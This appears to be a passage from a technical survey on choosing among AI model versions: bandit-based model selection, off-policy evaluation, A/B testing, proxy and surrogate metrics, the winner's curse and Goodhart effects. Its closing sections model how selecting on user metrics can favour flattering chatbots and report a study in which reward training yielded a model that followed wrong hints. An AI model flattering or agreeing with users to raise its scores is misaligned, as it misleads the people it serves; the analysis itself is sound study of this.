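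*Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile, 2023) presents D³RB, an algorithm that works out the guesses from the data. It assumes that a learner's regret after $n$ turns is at most $\hat d\sqrt{n}$ and starts with a small $\hat d$ for every learner. Each round has three steps.

1. The algorithm picks the learner with the smallest $\hat d\sqrt{n}$ and lets it act and learn.
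2. It compares that learner's average reward with the highest average of any learner. The learner may trail by $\hat d/\sqrt{n}$, plus an allowance for noise.
3. If it trails by more than that, the algorithm doubles its $\hat d$.

For example, suppose two learners have each had 100 turns with $\hat d = 1$, and one averages 0.5 while the other averages 0.7. Ignoring noise, the permitted gap is 0.1. The actual gap is 0.2, so the weaker learner fails and its $\hat d$ becomes 2. Its total is now 20 and the other's is 10, so the stronger learner gets the next 300 turns, after which their totals are equal. The weaker learner is never eliminated, which matters if it only started slowly.

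With high probability, the total regret after $T$ rounds with $M$ learners is at most on the order of

$$d^\star M\sqrt{T} + (d^\star)^2\sqrt{MT}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d^\star$ belongs to the learner with the lowest such constant. If $d^\star$ stays bounded, regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. Because $d^\star$ depends on how the learners actually did in this run, and not on how they do on average, the algorithm can take advantage of a lucky run by any of them.

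### Selecting a reward function while training

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to value models in *ORSO*, short for Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization. Their robots have a known task, such as running fast, and a task reward that measures success. Training on the task reward alone often works poorly because it gives the robot too little guidance, so engineers train on a substitute called a shaping reward, which might also include points for staying upright. ORSO chooses among candidate shaping rewards.

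1. A language model (GPT-4) writes several reward functions as computer code, and ORSO discards any that don't run.
2. ORSO starts a separate policy for each one.
3. A selection algorithm such as D³RB picks a reward function, and ORSO trains its policy for about a hundredth of a normal training run.
4. ORSO scores the policy on the task reward, updates its records and returns to step 3.
5. When the budget runs out, ORSO returns the policy with the best task score, along with the reward function that produced it.

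It can also ask the language model for better reward functions partway through.

ORSO with D³RB guarantees that no candidate accumulates much more than six times the best candidate's regret, plus an allowance for noise. The guarantee assumes that one candidate leads in total reward at every stage and that its average reward keeps improving. A reward function that starts behind and later overtakes the others would break that assumption, although D³RB might still find it in practice.

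Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, including a running humanoid and two robot hands. With the largest training budget, it achieved 56% higher task reward than the usual method of training every candidate fully. On average, its policies were as good as those trained on rewards experts designed by hand. On some tasks, it took about as long on one GPU as the usual method did on eight. In a test with 48 and then 96 candidates, D³RB reliably found a good one, but greedier algorithms sometimes committed to a candidate too early.

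These results depend on having a task reward that everyone accepts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is hard to write even for a robot dog that should walk with a "nice" gait. ORSO can identify which training reward makes a humanoid run fastest, but a chatbot developer who doesn't know what the chatbot should aim for has no task reward to give ORSO. All of ORSO's training also took place in a simulator, where a bad policy harms nobody. A live version for chatbots would expose users to dozens of half-trained models.

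Two papers extend the approach. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) forecasts how much each partly trained policy will improve and gives the next round of training to the one with the highest optimistic forecast. *Improved Training Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* uses model selection to choose settings such as the size of each training update.

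### Learning from old logs

A developer can sometimes estimate how a candidate would do without deploying it, by reweighting records of what the current system did. This is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method is importance weighting:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, y_i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the current system, $\pi$ is the candidate, and $y_i$ is the outcome after the system took action $a_i$ in situation $x_i$. Outcomes count more if the candidate would have taken that action more often.

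Suppose the current chatbot randomly gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. In 1,000 logged conversations, 400 of the 800 short answers and 130 of the 200 long ones solved the task. The candidate would give long answers 70% of the time. Each short answer therefore gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each long one gets 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The candidate's estimated success rate is (400 × 0.375 + 130 × 3.5)/1,000, or 60.5%.

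The estimate is right on average, but it relies heavily on the 200 long answers and is only about as precise as 390 conversations with the candidate itself. If the current chatbot never gave long answers, the log would contain no information about them. Relying heavily on a few answers is a bigger problem with chatbots, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the candidate were 5% more likely than the current chatbot to produce each token of a 200-token answer, that answer would get a weight of about 17,000.

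Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) combine logs with a few live runs in *Active Offline Policy Selection*. They treat each log-based estimate as a first noisy measurement, then use an upper confidence bound to choose which policy to run next. The method also assumes that policies which act alike get similar results, so running one updates the predictions for its neighbours. (Facebook's engineers combined simulated and live results in a similar way when they tuned feed weights.)

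Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that stacked objects. It chose among 20 policies at a time, and after fewer than 200 runs its choice was better than the one based on logs alone. They also used its predictions to pick five of 69 saved versions of the best policy, and all five beat the previous best, by 1.55% to 4.95%. In a simulated robotics task, raising the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference, because the extra policies weren't much more diverse. But when the log-based estimates were very bad, ignoring them could give better results.

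Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, picking the best policy from logs is no easier than estimating how good each one is. Suppose someone has a method that always picks the better of two policies, and wants to know the value of policy P. They compare P with an artificial policy that earns a fixed reward. If the method picks P, then P's value is higher than that reward, so they raise the reward and compare again. If not, they lower it. After a few rounds, they have a close estimate of P's value. Any reliable selection method can therefore also be used for evaluation, so it must need about as much data.

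With $A$ possible actions at each of $H$ steps, a method that reliably comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy can need on the order of $A^{H-1}/\epsilon^2$ logged episodes. With ten actions, every extra step multiplies the requirement by ten. Evaluation is much easier if the log covers what all the candidates would do, but ordinary logs may not. On two Atari games, Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried consistently beat picking a policy at random. Those logs may have covered the candidates poorly, since they included no exploration designed to cover them. A developer who can't tell how well a log covers the candidates has good reason to test a few of them live.

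### Sharing results between similar policies

Two recent methods make live tests cheaper when candidates often do the same thing. In an ordinary A/B test of two feeds, many users would see the same top post under either version. Jeunen (2026) points out in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* that those outcomes add noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. His method weights each outcome by

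$$w = \frac{\pi(a \mid x) - \pi'(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two policies and $\pi_0$ is the mixture of them that the test creates. The weight is zero when the policies are equally likely to take the action. Suppose they always agree on 90% of requests. A one-point difference overall must then come from a ten-point difference on the remaining tenth, and the test needs only about a tenth as many users. Jeunen has tested this only in simulations.

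In *Fast A/B/n Testing*, Wen (2026) goes further by sharing one outcome among all policies that would take the same action in the same situation. A policy needs a separate outcome only when it disagrees with the policy it is linked to. If four challengers each disagree with the current system on 20% of requests, a round needs an average of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 outcomes instead of five. The estimates remain unbiased because each policy's results have the same probabilities as if it were running alone.

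Wen tested this on language models' recorded answers to two benchmarks. On RewardBench, with twelve models, it needed about 80% of the usual number of outcomes. On MMLU-Pro, with six policies (three models, each with two prompt styles), it needed about 40%. Precision was similar to a full test's in both cases. But these models were choosing between two responses or among at most ten options. Two chatbots writing freely almost never produce the same answer word for word, so they would have few outcomes to share. The savings are more realistic for feeds, or for simple choices a chatbot makes, like whether to search the web.

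### Why chatbots break the assumptions

Bandit algorithms usually assume that each result arrives before the next decision. A chatbot developer who measures whether people return after two weeks has to wait two weeks for each result. If 11,000 new users arrive each day, all 154,000 people in the five-chatbot example would be assigned a chatbot before the first result came in, so the algorithm couldn't adapt. Ho and Thomas include a user's outcome only after a fixed period, such as seven days. This keeps recent and older users comparable, but it doesn't make the results arrive sooner.

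Predictions can reduce the number of slow results needed. Ji and colleagues predict the outcome for past users and for everyone in the test, then use the predictions to correct for having drawn unusually promising or unpromising people. This works even if the predictions are badly biased, as long as they are correlated with the true outcomes. With plenty of past data, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the estimate by about a quarter. In one example, a business uses free language models to help choose which commercial model to buy. The developer still has to observe the true outcome for users in the test, so this doesn't remove the delay.

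Most of these methods also assume that users' behaviour doesn't change during the test. Suppose two identical chatbots solve 60% of tasks on weekdays, when people bring work, and 70% at weekends. Each gets 500 users over the weekdays. By Saturday, a lucky streak has led the algorithm to send more users to the first chatbot, which gets 900 users at the weekend while the second gets 100. The first chatbot's overall rate is now 66.4% and the second's is 61.7%, although they are identical. Giving each chatbot a fixed share of users avoids this problem, which is one reason companies still prefer fixed shares. A developer who changes the shares can compare the chatbots within each day and then average the differences.

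Finally, the methods assume that one person's version doesn't affect anyone else's results. That is doubtful for a coding assistant, since a programmer with version A may have to repair code that a colleague wrote with version B. The developer can assign whole teams to one version, but teammates tend to have similar results, so the test needs more users. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the design effect is 1.95, and the test for a one-point gap needs about 73,000 users per arm instead of 37,500. Assigning whole teams doesn't help if the chatbots learn from users during the test and share their training data, because each then learns from the other's conversations. Wen cites research in which sharing data this way could reverse which of two bandit algorithms came out ahead.

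## Choosing the outcome to measure

Every method for choosing among candidates starts from an outcome metric. Quick feedback is often weak evidence of whether a system helped people, and better evidence can take months to arrive. Developers therefore usually compare candidates on a measure that is available sooner than the outcome they care about.

### What developers measure

| Metric | What it captures | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
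| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether someone liked or disliked one response enough to react | Seconds | People who press neither, and mistakes nobody has noticed yet |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers looks better | Seconds to minutes | Anything that happens after the choice |
| Time spent, number of messages | How much people use the system | Same day | Why they use it so much |
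| Task completion | Whether people got what they came for | Minutes to days | Tasks whose success nobody can check |
| Kept edits | Whether a programmer keeps the model's code | Minutes to weeks | Hidden faults, and edits the model avoided making |
| Retention | Whether people come back | Days to months | Why they come back |
| Survey | What people think when asked | Days | People who don't answer |
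| Later report of satisfaction or regret | A judgement made with hindsight | Months | People who have left, and which version they are judging |

User ratings can distinguish between models in ordinary use. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users' satisfaction with a coding agent differed by 5.86% between two versions of Claude, and by 3.1% depending on whether the agent made a plan first. But people can be less satisfied with a system that serves them better. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses logs from a health-coaching chatbot to estimate the effect of always using its tools instead of never using them. With constant tool use, the estimated objective outcome improved but satisfaction fell in two of four groups of users.

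Time spent is harder to interpret, because a long conversation can mean that the user is absorbed or confused, as *BoRP* (2026) points out. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how one company measured engagement with every new version of its character chatbots in a week-long test. The company also counted problems such as false refusals, preachy answers and ignored instructions, and these counts can help explain a change in engagement.

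OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts task completion ahead of time spent and clicks. But users rarely say that they have finished, so developers have to infer it, often by asking another language model to judge the conversation. Such judges vary in quality. *SkillChain* (2026) compares one with human labels on answers from a shopping assistant. The judge agreed with the human labels in over 90% of cases on three criteria, but in only 64% on the fourth, even after the researchers left out ties.

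OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It could ask people in a survey whether that is why they return, but most won't answer. Asking people after six months whether they are glad they used a chatbot gets closer to a considered judgement. But by then, those with the most regrets may have left. And a company that often updates its model won't know which version the remaining users are judging unless it has kept some users on each version.

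### When worse results raise the metric

A bug at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results during an experiment. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Both metrics were among the company's main long-term goals, but they rose because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked more adverts because the adverts looked better than the results.

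Kohavi and colleagues found the problem by splitting the number of searches into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{searches}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{searches}}{\text{session}}$$

Of the three factors that make up total searches, the developer fixes the number of users when setting up an A/B test. Searches per session are ambiguous, since more searches may mean that the first one failed, while fewer may mean that people gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its criterion because satisfied users come back more often. Suppose a bad version cuts sessions per user from 10 to 9.8 a month but raises searches per session from 2 to 2.25. Total searches go up by 10%, and only the drop in sessions per user shows that people are starting to leave.

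Metrics like sessions per user and retention move very little, however. *SERM* (2026) describes a live test of a model that judges the relevance of search results. Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, while 14-day retention rose by only 0.036%. If half of users normally return, that relative gain is 0.018 percentage points. By the usual formula, a test would need about 120 million people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Developers use proxy metrics partly to avoid the wait, and partly because few of them have the 240 million users that a two-arm test would need.

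### Surrogacy and the surrogate index

A proxy can replace a long-run outcome if the new version affects the outcome only through the proxy. Statisticians call a version of this condition surrogacy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write it as

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the version a user received, $Y$ is the long-run outcome, $S$ is one or more proxies and $X$ is what the developer knew about the user beforehand. The formula means that if we already know $S$ and $X$, learning which version the user had wouldn't improve a prediction of $Y$.

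The surrogate index combines the proxies into a prediction of the long-run outcome:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The developer fits this prediction to old records that contain both the proxies and the outcome. After a short test, they predict $Y$ for every user and compare the average predictions in the two arms. This also requires comparability, meaning that the proxies predict the outcome the same way in the old records as in the test.

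Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California whose nine-year results were already known. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and fitted the index to data from three others. Data on employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first year and a half gave estimates close to the long-run effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from estimating that effect directly.

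### A proxy that moves the wrong way

Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of keen and casual users. The developer wants to know how many will still be using it in three months, and takes messages sent in the first week as a proxy.

| | Messages, old version | Still using it, old version | Messages, new version | Still using it, new version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen users | 40 | 80% | 46 | 77% |
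| Casual users | 10 | 40% | 16 | 37% |
| Everyone | 25 | 60% | 31 | 57% |

The new version asks needless questions, so everyone sends six more messages and a few more people give up. Under the old version, sending 30 more messages was associated with 40 points higher retention, or 1.33 points per message. An index fitted to those records predicts that the new version will raise retention from 60% to 68%, but retention falls to 57%. The index still correlates with retention within each arm, because keen users send more messages and stay longer.

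*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac deaths. In later trials, the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

In the chatbot example, annoyance affected retention without going through the proxy. The index can also fail when nothing bypasses the proxy. In an example from Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, $T$ is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and $U$ is something that affects both proxy and outcome, such as keenness:

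$$S = T + U, \qquad Y = S + U$$

The new version raises $S$ by 1 and therefore raises $Y$ by 1. But in old records, $T$ is always 0, so $S$ equals $U$ and $Y$ equals $2S$. An index fitted to those records predicts that $Y$ rises by 2 for each unit of the proxy $S$, which is twice the true effect.

Surrogacy is also hard to check. If one dataset contains the versions and another contains the long-run outcomes, no test on them can show whether surrogacy holds. Even when some users' outcomes are available, a test can miss serious errors. Chen used a surrogate index on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Its estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic test detected the problem in only 11% of random splits of the data. Chen recommends using the outcomes that have already arrived to correct the predictions, which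 gains less precision but doesn't depend on surrogacy.

Permanent changes are also difficult to evaluate because, unlike a job-training course that ends, a new chatbot keeps affecting people after the test. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard surrogate method is generally biased when the treatment continues. The paper's alternative predicts each future period's behaviour from the period before it. In two experiments on the messaging service WeChat, each with over a million users, this reduced bias by 59.8% on average compared with simpler forecasts.

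### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of tests can look for proxies that moved in the same direction as the long-run outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

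$\Delta^N$ and $\Delta^P$ are a new version's true effects on the outcome and the proxy. $\Xi$ is the variance of the noise in the proxy's measured effect, and $\text{Var}(\Delta^P)$ is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. The numerator raises the ratio for a proxy that moves with the outcome, and the denominator lowers it for one that a test can't measure precisely.

Noise shrinks as the test grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, and proxy B has a true correlation of 0.6. In a test with a million users, A's noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects, and B's is half the variance of its true effects. A's quality is then 0.30 and B's is 0.49. With a hundred million users, A's quality rises to 0.87 and B's to 0.60, so the developer should switch to A.

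Measuring the true correlation is difficult, because each experiment estimates both effects on the same people. If one arm happens to get more keen users, its clicks and its retention will both look better, even if the two versions are identical. Across many experiments, the estimates therefore follow

$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{covariance of true effects} + \text{covariance of noise}$$

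Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with simulated experiments in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then have a correlation of (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 0.53, which makes a weak proxy look fairly good. In their real data, the noise in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-run outcome.

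Their solution is a hierarchical model, which treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise. The company can estimate the noise from the variation between users within an experiment, and the model uses this estimate to infer how the true effects vary together. An optimiser then finds the weighted mix of proxies with the highest quality for a test of a given size. On 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, the new mix had a quality of 0.30 on held-out tests, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of mixing the same three proxies and 0.26 for the best single proxy. The improvement was modest, and even the new mix tracked the long-run outcome rather loosely.

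Removing the shared noise isn't always wise, though. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 possible proxies in 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando, where about 90% of the variation in measured long-run effects was noise. Suppose proxy A's true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The observed values are then 2.0 and 1.2, a lead of 0.8 for A. Subtracting the noise cuts that lead to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty as large as before, so telling the two apart equally reliably would take sixteen times as many experiments.

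In simulations based on Zalando's data, uncorrected estimates ranked two proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected estimates did better because metrics that were correlated across customers also tended to respond together to changes in the product. That may not be true elsewhere. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks and lowers purchases, even if the people who click most also buy most. Shared noise would then favour the wrong proxy. Netflix judges proxies more directly, by estimating how much the company would have gained from acting on them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how comparing proxies this way on 123 past tests led the company to adopt a new metric.

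### What platforms have learned

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The organisers drafted claims about long-term effects, which the participants discussed and revised. Their standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change would affect the number of daily users six months later. They noted that chatbot developers may face a similar problem.

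Tests typically last between three days and three months. Participants had trouble finding a better predictor of a metric's long-run value than its short-run value, called an "autosurrogate". They also preferred simple proxies to elaborate indices, because managers stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it changed.

Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Part of the evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 Netflix tests. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. But when most tests find no significant effect, two methods can agree on nearly all of them and still differ on which versions to approve. Of the versions that qualified for approval on their 63-day results, 79% in one analysis and 65% in another also qualified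 on their 14-day predictions.

The three exceptions, where participants did expect reversals, were aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to signals of content quality. The last matters a great deal for choosing a value model. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, who were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. A two-week test would probably have led both companies to pick the wrong value model.

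Participants also described how a good proxy can stop working once teams aim for it. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without doing much for day-60 activity. Proxies learned from tests of notifications may also mislead in tests of ranking. Checking proxies requires long experiments, and few platforms have enough of those to learn a proxy from them. Teams usually stop bad versions early, so the long experiments contain few failures. Short tests also over-represent heavy users and can miss people who don't visit during the test. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

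### Blending a proxy with the real target

Sometimes a test measures the target itself, but too imprecisely to decide by. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects ("north star" is the industry's name for the metric a company really wants to improve):

$$\hat Z = a\hat P + (1-a)\hat Y$$

$\hat P$ is the measured effect on the proxy and $\hat Y$ is the measured effect on the target. The developer launches a version if $\hat Z$ is significantly above zero. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are close to

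$$A \propto \left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

scaled to add up to 1. $\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the two metrics vary together across past experiments, and $\Gamma$ is the part of it that concerns the target. $\Omega$ is the variation between users, $n$ is the number of users per arm and $z$ is the threshold for significance. The noise term shrinks as $n$ grows, so weight shifts to the target. With the settings in Chou's simulations, the proxy gets 93% of the weight at 1,000 users per arm, 21% at 10,000 and 11% at 20,000.

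When a developer decides by the proxy alone, larger tests lead to more false positives. If a version raises clicks but does nothing for the target, a larger test is more likely to detect the extra clicks, and the developer will then confidently launch a useless version.

Chou applied the formula to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the target. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the median size of five million users per arm, the formula gave clicks 52% of the weight and plays 48%. Below about two million it used only clicks, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90%. Above two million, the blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone, though Netflix keeps the amounts confidential. These returns come from the fitted model, not from new tests decided by the blend.

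### One score and its limits

Companies often combine several metrics into an overall evaluation criterion, a single score they use to judge whether a version succeeds. Choosing the weights for this score requires value judgements, as does setting limits on guardrail metrics.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) considers policies that set minimum prices in an advertising market. It measures value to advertisers as clicks plus ten times conversions (such as purchases), and rejects any policy that keeps less than 97% of the current value. Suppose the current policy brings 1,000 clicks and 20 conversions, for a value of 1,200. A new policy that brings 900 clicks and 27 conversions has a value of 1,170. It passes because it keeps 97.5% of the current value. If a conversion counted for five clicks instead of ten, the new policy would keep only 94% and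 fail. It would also fail if the limit were 98%. The company could ask advertisers what a conversion is worth to them, but that wouldn't determine how much they should have to lose for the company's benefit.

The type of test matters too. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes an experiment at Spotify meant to increase minutes of music, with minutes of podcasts as a guardrail. The company requires evidence that any loss in podcast listening is smaller than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and podcast listening falls by 0.3%. The version passes if the margin of error is 0.5 points, because the loss is then at most 0.8%, but it fails if the margin is one point, because the loss could be 1.3%. If the company only checked for a significant fall, the version would pass in both cases, and a team could get a harmful version through by running a small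 test.

*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) argues that fixing such limits forces an organisation to declare how much loss it will accept for faster development. It suggests that a central board set the limits, along with the weights between unlike metrics. Setting them before the test prevents a team from looking at the results and then choosing weights that make its own candidate win. If the results change people's minds about the weights, as Dewey would expect, the team can use the new weights in the next test.

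People may make exceptions even to a fixed limit. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on a recommendation system. When a version breaches a guardrail, it goes to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. Those reviewers are deciding how much of one metric to trade for another, and if they decide case by case, people outside the review may never learn what rate they used.

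## What picking the top scorer does to the score

The candidate with the highest measured score usually performs worse after launch than its test suggested, even when the metric is sound and nobody has trained a model on it. If the metric also rewards something harmful, the winner can be worse than a candidate chosen at random. Both are forms of the Goodhart effect, in which a metric becomes a less reliable measure of what it stands for once someone uses it to select.

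### The winner's curse

The name comes from auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Even if the bidders' guesses are right on average, the person with the highest guess wins, and that guess is usually too high. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some.

In an A/B test, the candidates are the bidders. Suppose each has a true value $V$, and the test measures

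$$Y = V + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Measure everything relative to the average candidate, and let $V$ and $\varepsilon$ follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of $Y$ is $\sqrt{2}$. With ten candidates, the winner's measured lead therefore averages 2.18. Half the variation in $Y$ comes from $V$, so the true lead averages only 1.09.

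The winner is still a good choice here, since 1.09 is well above average, but it would be a mistake to expect 2.18. With a hundred candidates, the winner is better (1.77), but its measured lead is 3.55, so the shortfall is also larger. The errors also add up across launches. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on testing many versions at once, cites earlier work in which companies overstated their total impact by summing the effects of their significant experiments.

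### Shrinkage and replication

Shrinkage corrects the forecast by pulling each score towards the average. If the noise is independent of the true value, the best guess at the value of a candidate that scored $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid Y = y] = y \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

In the example, the fraction is a half. With ten times as many users, the noise variance would fall to 0.1 and the fraction would rise to 0.91. The developer can estimate both variances from past experiments, as companies do when they choose proxy metrics. A rule learned from past experiments might shrink the estimate from an unusual experiment too much, so *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) adds a separate factor for each experiment.

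Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every candidate's score has the same amount of noise, but it can change the winner when the tests differ in size. Suppose A scores 3 in a small test with a noise variance of 2, and B scores 2 in a larger test with a noise variance of 0.5. A's score shrinks to 1 and B's to 1.33, so the developer should pick B.

The other remedy is to test the winner again on new users. The noise in the second test played no part in choosing the winner, so the second measurement is right on average. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse* calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive. A developer can get some of the benefit by choosing the winner on one half of the original users and measuring it on the other, but that leaves fewer users for making the choice.

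Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developer needs to know. Suppose chatbot A truly solves 60% of tasks and B 59%, but the test measures 60.2% for A and 60.8% for B, so the developer launches B. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three errors. The estimate for B is 1.8 points above B's true rate and 0.8 points above the true rate of A, the best candidate. The difference between these, one point, is the regret from launching B instead of A. Correcting the estimate afterwards doesn't reduce the regret. In their simulations, choosing by the uncorrected scores from all users kept regret lowest. For estimating the winner's value, splitting the users worked best when the candidates were similar, and the uncorrected score was fine when they were far apart.

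### When flattery raises the score

Noise at least doesn't favour bad candidates. Now suppose the candidates also differ in a trait $S$, such as how much they flatter the user, which raises the metric and lowers the true value. Let $Q$ be the quality of a candidate's answers:

$$Y = Q + S + \varepsilon, \qquad V = Q - cS$$

The number $c$ is the harm that a unit of flattery does, measured in units of quality. Let $Q$, $S$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent, each with a variance of 1. The winner of ten now has an average measured lead of $1.54 \times \sqrt{3}$, or 2.67. Quality, flattery and luck vary equally, so each supplies a third of that lead, about 0.89. The winner's expected true gain over the average candidate is therefore

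$$0.89 - 0.89c$$

At $c = 1$ this is zero, so the experiment achieves nothing on average. At $c = 1.5$ it is about −0.44, so the developer would do better to pick a candidate at random.

More candidates and more users normally make a test better. Here they only make it better at finding whatever raises $Y$:

| | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 candidates, noise variance 1 | +0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
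| 10 candidates, no noise | +0.54 | 0 | −0.54 |
| 100 candidates, noise variance 1 | +0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| 100 candidates, no noise | +0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |

If the variances differ, the gain turns negative once $c$ exceeds $\text{Var}(Q)/\text{Var}(S)$. The danger therefore depends on both how harmful flattery is and how much the candidates differ in it. Selection can't increase flattery if all the candidates flatter equally. But when they are nearly equal in quality, which is likely after years of improvement, even mildly harmful flattery can make the gain negative.

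Replication doesn't help, because the trait works on new users too. If the developer tests the winner again, its lead shrinks from 2.67 to 1.78 as the luck disappears. The remaining lead would be the same whether $c$ were 0 or 1.5, even though it looks like solid confirmation.

A trait doesn't even have to raise the score to spread, as long as it tends to accompany something that does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this in reinforcement learning. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, the change in its average level $T$ over one training step is

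$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an output and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step makes that output more likely. The same equation covers picking one winner from ten candidates. The winner's $\omega$ is 10, everyone else's is 0, and the covariance comes to the winner's level of the trait minus the average.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from another person in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were right 50% of the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. At both 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. Models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and got 99% of the questions right. Training favoured agreeing with the hint because this led to the right answer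 often enough. The experiment studied training, but picking the winner of an A/B test relies on the same kind of correlation.

### Types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect. The winner's curse is the regressional type, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"), and shrinkage applies that Bayesian correction.

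The flattery model is close to a case that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where something besides the goal also raises the metric. If flattery were harmless, it would act as extra noise, and the winner's true gain would fall from 1.09 to 0.89. With purely regressional errors like these, a higher score still predicts a higher value. That no longer holds when flattery is harmful, because the most overrated candidates also tend to be the worst. A developer who knew $c$ could still use Bayes' rule to choose, and at $c = 1.5$ would pick the candidate with the lowest score. But the test provides no information about $c$, so the developer has to learn it some other way.

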